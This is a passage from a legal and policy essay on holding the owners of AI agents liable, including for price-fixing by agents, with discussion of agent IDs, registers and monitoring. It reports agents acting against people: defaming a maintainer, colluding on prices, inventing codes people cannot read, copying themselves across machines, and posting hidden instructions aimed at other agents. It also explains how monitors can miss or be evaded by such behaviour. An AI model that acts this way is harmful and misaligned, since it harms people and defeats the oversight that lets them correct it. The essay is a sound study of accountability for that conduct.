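Advocate General Wathelet, the court's adviser in the case, had proposed a harsher rule. He would have presumed the client liable unless it showed that the contractor had gone beyond its job, that the client had taken precautions in choosing and monitoring the contractor, and that it had responded properly once it found out. The blog post *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour* welcomes the court's refusal to follow him, but criticises the condition about foresight. The judges took that condition from an earlier case, in which the firm had attended meetings with other cartel members and so had good grounds to predict what they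 would do. A client that has attended no meetings and knows nothing of the contractor's dealings would have no such grounds.

An OpenClaw agent does not look like an independent contractor under this test. It does not sell its services to anyone, and its owner can rewrite its instructions whenever she likes. A European court would have good reason to treat it as part of her business, even if the court regarded it as a tool rather than a kind of employee. The court could then treat messages the agent received as messages to the business, so an owner could not escape liability merely because she had never looked at them. A court would have to extend *VM Remonts*, which concerned human workers, but this is still the most direct way in existing European law to hold all forty resellers liable.

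A reseller who rents a negotiating service from a technology company is closer to Pārtikas kompānija. The technology company may well be an independent contractor, and if it also serves twenty-nine of her competitors, its position is much like that of the subcontractor that handled three bids. The reseller's liability would then depend largely on whether she could have foreseen the collusion. Blycha and colleagues argue that people who deploy AI agents ought to know such harm is possible, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published. If judges agreed, many owners could be liable under the condition that the blog post thinks unworkable, particularly those who had turned off the permission requests and so accepted some risk.

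### Token holders as partners

Partnership law can make people liable for a group's debts even if they never meant to form a group. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Unless they have agreed otherwise, each partner is jointly and severally liable for everything the partnership owes.

American courts have applied this law to decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO manages money or software through programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. People who hold its tokens vote on what it should do. They may be strangers and know little about the decisions others make in the DAO's name.

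The founders of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading system, handed control to a DAO in August 2021. That November, a hacker tricked one of its developers into exposing the system's private keys and took about $55 million. Nineteen users, who had lost about $1.7 million of this, sued the founders and several companies as partners in the DAO, alleging that it had been careless about security. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California let the negligence claim proceed against at least some of the defendants. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the court found that the users had plausibly described a general partnership among the token holders.

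The ruling did not find anyone liable. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that, at this stage, a court must assume the facts in the complaint are true. Dechert also notes that the judge criticized one founder, Kyle Kistner, for saying that bZx had become a DAO to avoid regulators.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, sued the successor, Ooki DAO, for running an illegal trading platform. According to Ifrah Law, the CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a voluntary group with a common objective, and argued that people joined it by voting with their tokens. In June 2023 the judge ordered the DAO, not each voter, to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading, as McGinley (2023) announced in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*. The CFTC won by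 default because nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the judgment has little weight as a precedent. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reports that legal experts still advised DAO members to take note.

The fullest reasoning comes from *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency, uses it to help run the Ethereum blockchain and keeps 5% of the rewards this earns. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss and sued because nobody had registered them as securities. One founder lived in Cyprus, another lived on a remote Australian island territory, and nobody knew where the third was. So Samuels also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens, arguing that they were partners in Lido.

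Dolphin, a company that appeared in Lido's place, argued that Lido was only autonomous software, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees, and only an organisation run by people does such things. Chhabria also held that Samuels did not have to name every partner or say when each had joined.

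Samuels argued that the partners were the investors who could meaningfully take part in running the business. The judge let the case proceed against three of the firms. Paradigm had allegedly guided Lido's development, Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in its governance, and Dragonfly had voted to sell itself more tokens. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint described little more than its purchase of tokens. Like the ruling in *bZx*, this one decided only whether the case could continue.

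According to the news site The Defiant, Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency business, objected that under the ruling even posting in a forum could make someone liable for other members' actions. His firm was a defendant, and the dismissal of Robot Ventures counts against his reading. But he was right to see some danger, because the judge left open the possibility that later evidence would show a wider partnership that included everyone who had voted or even held a token.

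These cases help the ticket buyers less than they seem to, because the forty resellers have no common treasury and do not share profits. Each runs her own business in competition with the others, and agreeing on a price does not make them co-owners. A partnership would be much easier to prove if their AI agents had pooled $100 each, bought tickets in bulk and voted on how to resell them. The owners would say that no human had voted and that the venture had no employees, which distinguishes it from Lido. The buyers could answer that every vote and every dollar came from an agent acting for an owner, who would have received the profits.

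### When nobody can tell whose agent did it

Sometimes the group matters only because the evidence has disappeared. Suppose one of the forty agents posted a lie about a rival ticket website, and the forum deleted its records before anyone could identify the agent.

Courts apply a rule that American lawyers call **alternative liability** to a similar problem. In the textbook example, two hunters carelessly fire toward a third person. One pellet hits him, and he cannot prove whose it was. Since both hunters were careless and one of them hit him, the court holds each hunter liable unless that hunter can show that the pellet was not his.

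This does not work well for the lie in the forum. Both hunters did something wrong, but thirty-nine of the resellers may be innocent, and a court has no good reason to make them prove it. Even if all forty had been careless, the chance that any one of them was responsible would be only 1 in 40. If the rival website could find only ten resellers, the owner of the agent that told the lie would probably not be among them.

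**Market-share liability** applies to larger groups of defendants. When many companies made the same harmful drug and patients cannot tell years later whose pills they took, some American courts have made each company pay in proportion to its share of the market. Over many patients, each company then pays for roughly the harm it caused. Other courts have rejected the rule, and those that accept it usually require the defendants to account for a substantial part of the market.

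Cases involving AI agents rarely have such a natural measure. A court could divide the harm by the number of agents, by the number of messages each one sent or by what each owner gained, and these methods could give very different results. Counting messages could be misleading, because an agent that posted a thousand times might have discussed only harmless matters, such as seating plans, while one that posted once might have started the trouble.

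Both rules help plaintiffs who cannot tell which member of a group harmed them. The ticket buyers know that all forty agents contributed, so they would be asking a court to divide the loss the same way without the uncertainty that justified doing so.

### What each reseller would pay

If the buyers can prove who was liable, the rule for dividing the loss makes little difference when they find everyone, but a great deal when some resellers are missing. The amounts below assume that every reseller the buyers find is liable and can pay, and that those who pay can settle up among themselves.

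| Rule | All forty found | Only ten found |
|---|---|---|
| Each reseller repays her own customers | $5,000 each; every buyer recovers in full | $5,000 each; customers of the ten recover in full and the rest get nothing |
| Each reseller pays a one-fortieth share of every buyer's loss | $5,000 each; every buyer recovers in full | $5,000 each; every buyer recovers a quarter |
| Joint and several liability | $5,000 each in the end, though the buyers may collect all $200,000 from one reseller | $20,000 each in the end; every buyer recovers in full |

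A court could reach the result in the last row through conspiracy, acting in concert, partnership or alternative liability. On the facts of the ticket forum, partnership and alternative liability almost certainly fail. Conspiracy and acting in concert also fail unless the court treats the agents' "intentions" and "knowledge" as their owners'. Market-share liability would produce the result in the middle row, but only if a court extended it to cover a known group. European competition law offers the best chance of holding all forty owners liable, because it could treat each agent as part of its owner's business.

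If only human knowledge counts, owners who didn't know what their agents were doing would not be liable. Suppose the buyers find ten resellers and can prove that four of them had read the forum and kept quiet. Those four could face the whole loss, or $50,000 each, while the six who never looked would pay nothing. That is fair if the six had no reason to look, but it would also encourage owners to avoid checking what their agents do.

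### Ruin for a small part

The main objection to group liability is that it can ruin someone for a very small contribution. Under joint and several liability, a reseller who gained $5,000 might have to pay $200,000 because she was the only one the buyers could find. In an American federal antitrust case, the law would triple the damages to $600,000 and give her no right to recover anything from the others. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for swarms of AI agents as an open legal question. They warn that the size of such a risk will discourage people from using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure it.

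The case for joint liability is that somebody has to bear the missing resellers' shares. If the ten resellers the buyers find do not pay the remaining $150,000, the buyers lose it, even though all they did was buy tickets. This argument is persuasive when the ten knew about the minimum price and went along with it. It is much less persuasive when they knew as little about it as the buyers did, although they still have no good claim to keep their own overcharges.

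Outside American federal antitrust law, a reseller who has paid more than her share can usually claim contribution from the others. When the investors in *Lido* complained that Samuels had not named every partner, Judge Chhabria answered that they could seek contribution from the missing partners, either by bringing them into the case or by pursuing them afterwards. But contribution helps a reseller only if she can find the others and they have money. In a machine-only space she may know them only by their agents' account names, and she would have to trace thirty or more strangers.

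Proportionate shares avoid this by limiting her liability to $5,000 from the start, but they leave the buyers to bear the missing shares. European law on cartel damages offers a compromise that could suit the resellers. Cartel members are normally jointly and severally liable, but a small or medium-sized firm generally pays only its own customers if its market share stayed below 5% and full liability would destroy it. If the forty resellers are the same size, none can have more than 2.5% of the market. The exception does not protect a firm that led the cartel or forced others to join.

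A right to withdraw openly would also make group liability fairer. *Eturas* already gives firms a version of it, since a travel agency could protect itself by objecting to the administrator without identifying the other agencies. Someone has to notice the price-fixing first, but an owner could leave that to her AI agent, instructing it to send the host an objection whenever other agents discuss future prices, leave the forum and message her. A court would also need to check what she charged afterwards, because the objection would mean little if her agent then charged the agreed minimum. In *Eturas*, a court could do this by checking whether an agency had kept giving discounts above the cap.

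## Can an act be traced to a person? Agent IDs and registration

A court can make someone pay only if the injured person can find them. The ticket buyers know which reseller sold them their tickets, but not which forum account was hers. To claim the other $195,000, they would have to identify the holders of thirty-nine more accounts. Someone defamed by an AI agent may be worse off, because they may never have dealt with its owner.

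### One message from the reseller's agent

Suppose the reseller's agent posted the message about asking $80 for a seat next week. In a forum without agent IDs, readers see only the message and an account name, such as SeatScout, which anyone could have picked.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID with two parts. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one running copy of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user. The attributes are other information that may be useful about that copy, such as its model, safety tests, past incidents and the other AI agents it has created. Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up the history of a particular Boeing 747.

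The ID has to identify a single copy because copies of the same model can behave differently. Their owners give them different instructions, and an attacker may have hijacked one of them. If thirty of the forty resellers use the same model, knowing the model would only narrow the buyers' search to those thirty.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, includes a complete sample ID for an AI agent that manages someone's email. The ID names the service that issued it, the company and model behind the agent, the user who delegated the task, and the purpose. It also lists the agent's permissions, which cover reading email, drafting email and viewing the calendar, but not sending email. The ID expires after 24 hours.

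The sample identifies the user only as "user_456". If the reseller's agent carried a similar ID, others in the forum could not tell from it who she was, but the issuer could look her up. A ticket buyer who wanted her name would have to ask the issuer, and would probably need a court order.

The issuer signs the ID with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a matching public key. If somebody forges an ID or changes a single character, the check fails. It doesn't catch a copied ID, however, so a thief can attach a genuine ID to another agent's messages. Chan and colleagues therefore want the system to bind the ID to each message the agent sends. Even then, readers have to trust the issuer, because a valid signature proves who issued the ID but doesn't prove that the information in it is true.

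An ID can also show what the owner has allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The proposal builds on OAuth, which people already use when they let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. The reseller would log in, choose what her agent may do and receive a signed credential that links her account, her agent and its permissions.

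Putting the limits in the credential has an advantage over writing them into the agent's instructions, which only the agent reads. If her credential allowed prices between $50 and $120, the software that runs her online shop could refuse a price of $150 even if the agent had misunderstood her or someone had tricked it. But the credential would not have stopped the message about the $80 seat, because she had allowed her agent to post in the forum. It would only have helped the buyers trace the message to her.

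A credential might not even identify the person behind an agent. South and colleagues accept several ways of linking a credential to a person, including a verified digital identity, an account with an employer or just an email address. An email address under a false name would pass the software's check, but the buyers would have nobody to sue.

### Helpers and cancelled credentials

The reseller's agent might create a second AI agent to watch rival prices. This helper would need permission to read the forum but not to change prices in her shop. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) states as a general rule that each time one agent passes authority to another, the permitted actions may shrink but must never grow. Otherwise a chain of helpers could end up with powers the owner never gave any of them.

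The helper's ID should also link to the ID of the agent that created it. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an AI agent to run an influence campaign. The agent creates many others, each targeting one person. An investigator who caught one of them could follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

Such chains are hard to check. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well when a person delegates to one agent, but no standard in use verifies a longer chain across several agents. A forum could confirm today that the reseller had authorised her own agent, but it might have to rely on a helper's unverified claims about the rest of the chain.

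If something goes wrong, the owner or the issuer can revoke the credential, which means cancelling it before it expires. In Blycha and colleagues' proposed scheme, cancelling an agent's credential also cancels every credential that its helpers derived from it. This works only where somebody checks whether a credential has been cancelled. In one of their examples, a search-and-rescue drone loses its radio link and cannot receive a cancellation until the link returns, so its authority also ends automatically at limits set before the flight. An ID that expires every 24 hours gives the reseller similar protection. But cancelling it would only withdraw her agent's permissions. The program would keep running on her computer, and the other resellers would keep the prices they had already copied.

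### What signatures prove today

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced, already lets AI agents from different companies find and talk to one another. Each agent has a card, a short file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it since the holder of a cryptographic key signed it. Otsuka and colleagues note that the protocol leaves decisions about identity and permission to other systems, so a signed card does not establish who owns a ticket agent or whether the owner has allowed it to agree on prices.

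With Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare uses, an AI agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against a published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests in much the same way, so a shop can distinguish it from an impostor using its name. The shop learns that the request came from OpenAI's service but not which customer the agent was acting for. This may be enough for liability, because a court could order OpenAI to look up the customer's account. An owner who runs OpenClaw at home has no such company between her agent and the shop.

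Blycha and colleagues point out that technical permission differs from legal authority. An employee with access to the right software can issue a credential in a company's name without the right to commit the company to a deal.

Otsuka and colleagues, citing other reports, say that only 21.9% of organisations give their AI agents separate identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys, which are long passwords that programs use. If five agents share a key, the records show the key but not which agent used it. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 for every human one. That count includes ordinary programs as well as AI agents. All these figures concern organisations, so they are a poor guide to the private owners who send agents to forums.

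Shared keys also don't necessarily prevent a lawsuit. If all five agents belong to one business, a customer can sue the business without knowing which agent caused the harm. The business has more need to know, because it has to find and fix the faulty agent.

### Who would keep the register

A private company can issue agent IDs and keep its records private, whereas registration depends on a public or shared register. The proposals differ mainly in what happens to an unregistered agent.

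Kolt's survey of the field, which Blycha and colleagues summarise, covers identifiers ranging from those that only reveal that an AI agent took part in something to those comparable to a business registration. The ticket buyers would gain little from learning that software had helped to set the price, since they need to know whose software it was.

In *Agents, Inc.* (2026), Kevin Werbach proposes three tiers, which Blycha and colleagues also describe. The basic tier gives an AI agent an identifier. In the standard tier, the owner also registers what the agent does, who is responsible for deploying it, what data it may use and how much autonomy it has. In return, the owner receives some legal protection. The full tier adds a dispute procedure and a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims. The bond would help the ticket buyers most, because it could pay them even if the reseller had already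 spent the overcharge.

Blycha and colleagues want to go further and make registration compulsory for any AI agent whose actions have serious consequences, as it is for companies, road vehicles and ships on international voyages. Before each transaction, the other side's software would check that the agent was registered and had authority to act, and refuse to deal with it if not. They recommend registering an agent when its owner creates it, because a later entry would not show who had authorised its earlier actions.

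Blycha and colleagues would also keep the registrar independent of AI companies, so that a government would not have to rely on a company's statements about its own agents. But the register's technical protocols come from a company, Nooriam, which currently maintains them. A government that adopted the scheme would depend on Nooriam for technical rules and certification, at least until an independent standards body took over, as they suggest one could. They also list practical testing among the open questions.

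| Scheme | What goes on record | Who keeps the record | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werbach's tiers | An identifier, then the agent's role and responsible deployer, then a bond | A registry modelled on company registration | Owners who register more gain legal protection |
| The A-corp of Arbel and colleagues | A company run by AI agents, and its human owner | A public register | Businesses must check credentials before significant deals |
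| The register of Blycha and colleagues | The agent, the person responsible and the limits of its authority | A government or an accredited independent registrar | Participating businesses refuse unregistered agents |
| European Union database | Certain high-risk AI systems and their providers | The European Union | Providers must register before putting a system on the market |
| China's proposed platform | The agent's developer, method of deployment, capabilities and certification | A central platform | Others can look the agent up |

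The two official schemes in the table are of limited use for finding an agent's owner. The EU AI Act's database records the company that provides a system, not each person who uses it, and Blycha and colleagues think most AI agents probably fall outside it. China's internet regulator called for a central platform in its 2026 guide on AI agents, and a national committee is drafting standards for agents' identity codes. But the platform is planned to hold information about the agent and its developer, so it too might leave out the person who sent the agent.

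The United States and Singapore have so far issued guidance. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on agent identity, but Otsuka and colleagues say it lacks implementation instructions. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to extend identity management to AI agents so that they can track each agent and establish who is accountable for it. None of these documents creates a register where the ticket buyers could look up an account from the forum.

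### Moltbook's owners and keys

Moltbook shows what can go wrong when a host keeps the only record of who owns which agent. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site on 31 January 2026, three days after it opened. Within minutes, they found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about who may read and change what, but Moltbook had set none.

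Anyone on the internet could therefore read the secret keys of about 1.5 million AI agents and use them to post under the agents' names. The database also exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services. Moltbook first blocked access to the keys, but the researchers found they could still rewrite other people's posts, and they changed a live one to prove it. Moltbook finished its repairs a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it, and reset the agents' keys.

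The 1.5 million agents on Moltbook belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The average is probably misleading, because the site had no limit on registrations and one person with a simple program could have created a huge number of accounts. Wiz concluded that the site was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". The figures support the claim that owners had fleets, but they don't show how closely the owners directed what their agents wrote.

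If the ticket forum had suffered the same breach, the reseller could have claimed, perhaps truthfully, that somebody else used her agent's key to post the message about the $80 seat. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) lists hijacking as a possible explanation for an account's behaviour, and warns that someone can run a fleet of agents and deny owning them. A poorly protected ID system gives guilty owners an excuse, and it can also lead to innocent owners being blamed for what a thief did.

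In February, Moltbook tried to improve its checks by giving anyone who posts a puzzle that language models solve much faster than people. But a person can write a program that sends the puzzle to a model, and even a perfect puzzle would show only that a machine was posting, not who owned it.

By 6 June 2026, the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents and described 206,839 of them (about 7%) as human-verified. Owners claim their agents through a post on X, so a claim mainly shows that someone controls an X account. If the owner opened that account under an invented name, the injured person still has to persuade X or a court to help find them. An unverified agent can sometimes be traced too, since a host may have other evidence, such as an internet address.

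### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's maintainers, turned the code down, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Yao uses this incident as a test case. The agent had a name, a public account and a long record of activity, but its owner was unknown.

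Shambaugh investigated the agent in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. Records of the agent's GitHub activity showed that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that a machine was at work, but it did not identify the person who had set it up. Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable" and asked its operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To prove control of the agent, the operator was to send Shambaugh a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This improvised check served the same purpose as the signatures in an agent ID.

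The operator came forward in mid-February but never gave a name, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They said they had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and had switched between models from several companies. As a result, no single company could see everything the agent was doing. If asked to identify the customer behind the attack, any one of them might have had only part of the record.

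The operator denied ordering the attack. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. These are a careful victim's estimates, and a court would have wanted the operator's own records. Shambaugh also found clues about where the operator lived but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

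In the United States, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub or the model companies to disclose the operator's account details. That process is slow and expensive, and it fails if the details are false. A verified agent ID would have shortened it, but nobody required the operator to attach one, and the operator had kept the agent's accounts separate from their own.

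### Owners who do not want to be found

The greatest weakness of agent IDs is that the people most likely to cause harm have the most reason not to register, because registering an agent makes its owner easier to sue. They can run an open model with free software on their own computers, where no company issues or checks IDs.

Blycha and colleagues describe an even harder case, in which AI agents copy themselves. In a simplified test by Anthropic, an openly available model spread to all eight machines of a small network in four of five trials. No register would list a person responsible for copies like these. Blycha and colleagues answer that such an agent would still need to buy computing power or sell its work, and that registered businesses could refuse to deal with it. They concede that this protection grows only as more agents register.

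Refusal works best against agents that need money. The ticket resellers eventually have to take payments from the public, and a payment company could insist on knowing who they are. But an AI agent posting a lie needs only a forum that will accept it. If one host demands an ID, the agent can go to another. No central authority can make every host demand one in what Reid and colleagues call open environments.

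Chan and colleagues would let services slow down agents without IDs rather than exclude them, for example by allowing them fewer financial transactions. This keeps services open to people who have a good reason not to identify themselves. Slowing an agent down would limit it if it needs to make thousands of payments, but a single post can ruin a person's reputation.

The law could also discourage anonymity by making businesses that skip credential checks share liability, as Arbel and colleagues suggest. If the host of the ticket forum had to pay for any reseller whom nobody could identify, it would have a good reason to find out who was sending agents there. Some owners would still cheat, for instance by registering an agent in the name of a friend with no money, which would leave the buyers suing someone who could not pay.

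Another objection is that one person can have many identities. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at almost no cost. If all the identities lead back to the same person, a court can order that person to pay for everything, so the problem for liability is not serious. It is a bigger problem for the others in the forum. Forty accounts that seem to agree on a price might belong to four people, and a reseller who followed the apparent consensus would have misjudged the market. A register could show that accounts share an owner without naming the owner.

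There is also no obvious body that everyone would trust to issue the IDs. Ramil and colleagues argue that AI agents appear and disappear too quickly, and on too many platforms that distrust one another, for a central registrar to keep up. They prefer identifiers that an agent can create for itself from a pair of cryptographic keys. Such an identifier can prove that the same key signed two messages, but a ticket buyer also needs to know whose key it was. Ramil and colleagues therefore tie the agent to a human who already has an ordinary login or digital identity, though somebody must still have checked that the human is real.

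AI companies know their paying customers, but would be vouching for their own products. A host can check its users, but may do so as badly as Moltbook did. A government could check passports, but would then have a list of who runs which AI agent. Chan and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by the certificates that secure websites, which became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted them. But checking who runs an agent is harder. Most website certificates confirm only that someone controls a web address, which a fraudster can also do.

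### Hidden names and court orders

A system that could identify every agent's owner would also help stalkers, employers and governments find people they dislike. A record meant to hold owners accountable can also harm them if it leaks. Moltbook's breach exposed owners' email addresses along with their agents' keys.

Chan and colleagues propose showing different parts of an ID to different readers. The forum might see that an agent has a verified owner, but only certain authorities could see the owner's name. They admit that anyone who receives a name can pass it on. Blycha and colleagues would also keep names out of public view. South and colleagues would let people use separate credentials for work and private life.

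American law also supports keeping names hidden until someone has a good reason to see them. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a local politician could not unmask an anonymous online critic without first producing enough evidence to support a defamation claim. A law that forced every AI agent to display its owner's name would probably face a strong constitutional challenge, because people may use agents to publish their own opinions. A system that hides the name but lets a court order the issuer to disclose it fits these decisions much better.

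It would also work reasonably well for the ticket buyers. They could show a judge the forum messages and the matching prices, and ask for the names behind the forty accounts. The judge could refuse a request from someone who only wanted to know who had criticised them.

Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified when an AI agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people. A rule limited to these cases would interfere less with speech, but it would miss part of what happened in the forum. The reseller's shop would have to check an ID before her agent changed a price or took a payment, which would connect her to the $80 ticket. Her agent also told thirty-nine competitors about the ticket in a forum message, and that message could be traced to her only if the forum checked the same ID before letting the agent post.

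## Can anyone see what the agents did together?

An agent ID would connect the message about the $80 seat to the reseller, but it would not show the ticket buyers how the other thirty-nine agents responded or what their shops charged the following week. To prove that there was a common minimum price, the buyers need someone to have kept a record of those responses and prices.

### Watching the agents and keeping logs

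*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses two measures besides IDs. In real-time monitoring, software checks an AI agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. An activity log records the agent's inputs and outputs so people can examine them later. A company can monitor without keeping logs, much as a messaging app can delete an abusive message immediately without saving anyone's chats.

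Monitoring software has to decide immediately, so it works best with clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out private data. A rule against telling competitors about future prices might have stopped the message about the $80 seat. The company could also pause an agent until its user approves the next step, as banks do when they suspect fraud. A log cannot stop anything, but investigators can use it later to look into questions nobody thought of in advance.

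What a log or a monitor shows depends on who runs it.

| Who could keep a record | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller | What her own agent read, wrote and did | What the other resellers' agents did outside the forum |
| The company that runs the model as a service | What every agent using its model read and wrote | Agents that use other models or run one on their owner's computer |
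| The host of the forum | Every message and the account that posted it | The prices the agents then set in their shops |
| A payment company | What customers paid at the shops it serves | The messages |

If thirty of the forty resellers use the same company's model, that company could see far more of the cartel than any one reseller could. But it may have promised not to keep logs. Chan and colleagues note that companies increasingly offer business customers a service without them, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. The ticket buyers would probably take longer than that to notice they had overpaid. Because some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, Chan and colleagues think logs may have to be kept long after that.

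### Why one complete log is not enough

Suppose the reseller's log is perfect. On Monday at 10:00 her agent reads 25 new posts, a few of them about prices. A minute later it posts that it will ask $80 for a seat next week. The following Monday it raises her price from $70 to $80, and she sells 500 tickets.

Someone reading this log might wonder about the message, but a $10 price rise at one shop isn't strange. The log doesn't show what the other shops did. Only a person who put all forty logs side by side would see that every shop had charged at least $80 from the same morning.

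An organisation can see everything its own AI agents do and still miss a pattern they are part of. Reid and colleagues call this the "population-scale monitoring gap". A simpler example comes from Moltbook, where an owner whose agent came across a post with hidden instructions for other agents would have seen only one odd post. A risk assessment that Reid and colleagues cite counted 506 attempts to instruct agents this way in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from a single source.

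Reid and colleagues propose joining the logs into a shared record in which each participant signs the part about its own agents. A signature commits the participant to the accuracy of its part, but does not prove that the recorded actions happened. Owners have little reason to volunteer evidence of a cartel that is making them money, so marketplace rules would have to require them to provide it.

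### What a host or a shared monitor could detect

Reid and colleagues imagine an online marketplace where the sellers' AI agents never exchange a message. Each agent notices that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so it stops undercutting them. Prices settle well above the competitive level. The marketplace could look for this logic in the agents' written reasoning, if sellers had to share it. It could also look for prices that rise together, and suspend the agents involved.

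Something similar has already happened with simpler software. Reid and colleagues report that margins in German petrol markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

Matching prices are only a warning sign, however. If a band announces that this tour will be its last, forty ticket sellers may all raise their prices within the hour because demand has risen. American law also allows a seller to copy a competitor's published price. An investigator would need the messages as well as the prices to tell whether the sellers colluded.

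The host of the ticket forum has the messages and could collect the prices from the resellers' websites. Without agent IDs, though, it might not know which account belonged to which reseller. A regulator or an industry body could combine the messages and prices, but an industry body would have to avoid passing each reseller's planned prices on to the others, as the AI agents did in the forum.

Outsiders can see some of what agents did together when the space is public. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses a 100-day archive of Moltbook with 3.1 million posts and 1.7 million comments from 179,062 agents. The archive is a good source for studying what agents say in public, but it is probably incomplete, since De Marzo and colleagues had 19 million comments to analyse. It also would not show what agents said in private messages.

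An open network has no host between the agents, so nobody can watch the whole group. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments, but forty small agents on forty home computers would not stand out. Organisations could pool their data voluntarily, but the members of a cartel would be the least likely to join, and Reid and colleagues say the methods for pooling data are at an early stage.

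### When people cannot read the messages

Someone who has every message still has to understand them. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested when AI agents stop writing to one another in ordinary English. Two agents had to treat a sick alien, which the researchers invented so that the models could not rely on what they knew about medicine. One agent could see the symptoms and apply treatments, while the other knew which treatment matched which symptom. Each character they sent used up a second.

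The researchers ran the task 120 times, for 15 rounds each, using three models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents had 2,000 characters per round in half the runs and 150 in the other half. In half of each group, the agents could also discuss earlier rounds at any length.

With 2,000 characters, the agents kept using English. With 150 characters and a chance to discuss what had gone wrong, they often agreed on short codes that people could not understand. The researchers used an older language model trained on English to score how unusual the messages were. The average score was about 320 when the agents had plenty of characters and no discussions, and about 1,700 when they had few characters and could discuss.

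These agents only needed to be brief. Nobody had asked them to hide anything, and they had no rival or monitor to hide from. Owners often pay for AI models by the amount of text, so agents outside the laboratory also face some pressure to be brief, though much less than in this experiment.

In the same experiment, a new agent that had seen the earlier messages and actions, but not the discussions, could learn the code. Even weaker models that had failed to invent a code could learn an existing one. An investigator might therefore be able to use another model to translate the code, as long as the log recorded what the agents did as well as what they wrote.

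Evidence from less controlled settings is mixed. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face developed shorthand on their hidden message board. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes a 16-day experiment with eight models. In some of the simulated worlds, up to half the messages were indecipherable. Beltoft, Brach and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages, and concluded that watching agents' surface behaviour may soon not be enough to control them.

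But proposing a language is much easier than getting thousands of strangers' agents to use it. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that new words on Moltbook did not lead to lasting changes in meaning. Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that Moltbook's agents run on finished models, which learn nothing from their conversations. That offers limited reassurance, because the agents that treated the alien picked up the codes without retraining, from the record of earlier rounds. An OpenClaw agent has a memory file that could serve the same purpose.

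Reid and colleagues suggest requiring agents to attach a plain explanation to any message that people cannot read. But the explanation might not match the agent's actual reasoning. They also warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor flags, because the agents may learn to collude in ways the monitor misses.

For the ticket buyers, an unreadable message would be a serious but surmountable problem. A code could hide which agent proposed $80, but every customer would still see the price.

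### What developers disclose

A single AI agent should be easier to check than an employee. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to automatically keep detailed records of what they do. Users and outsiders may not get to see these records, however.

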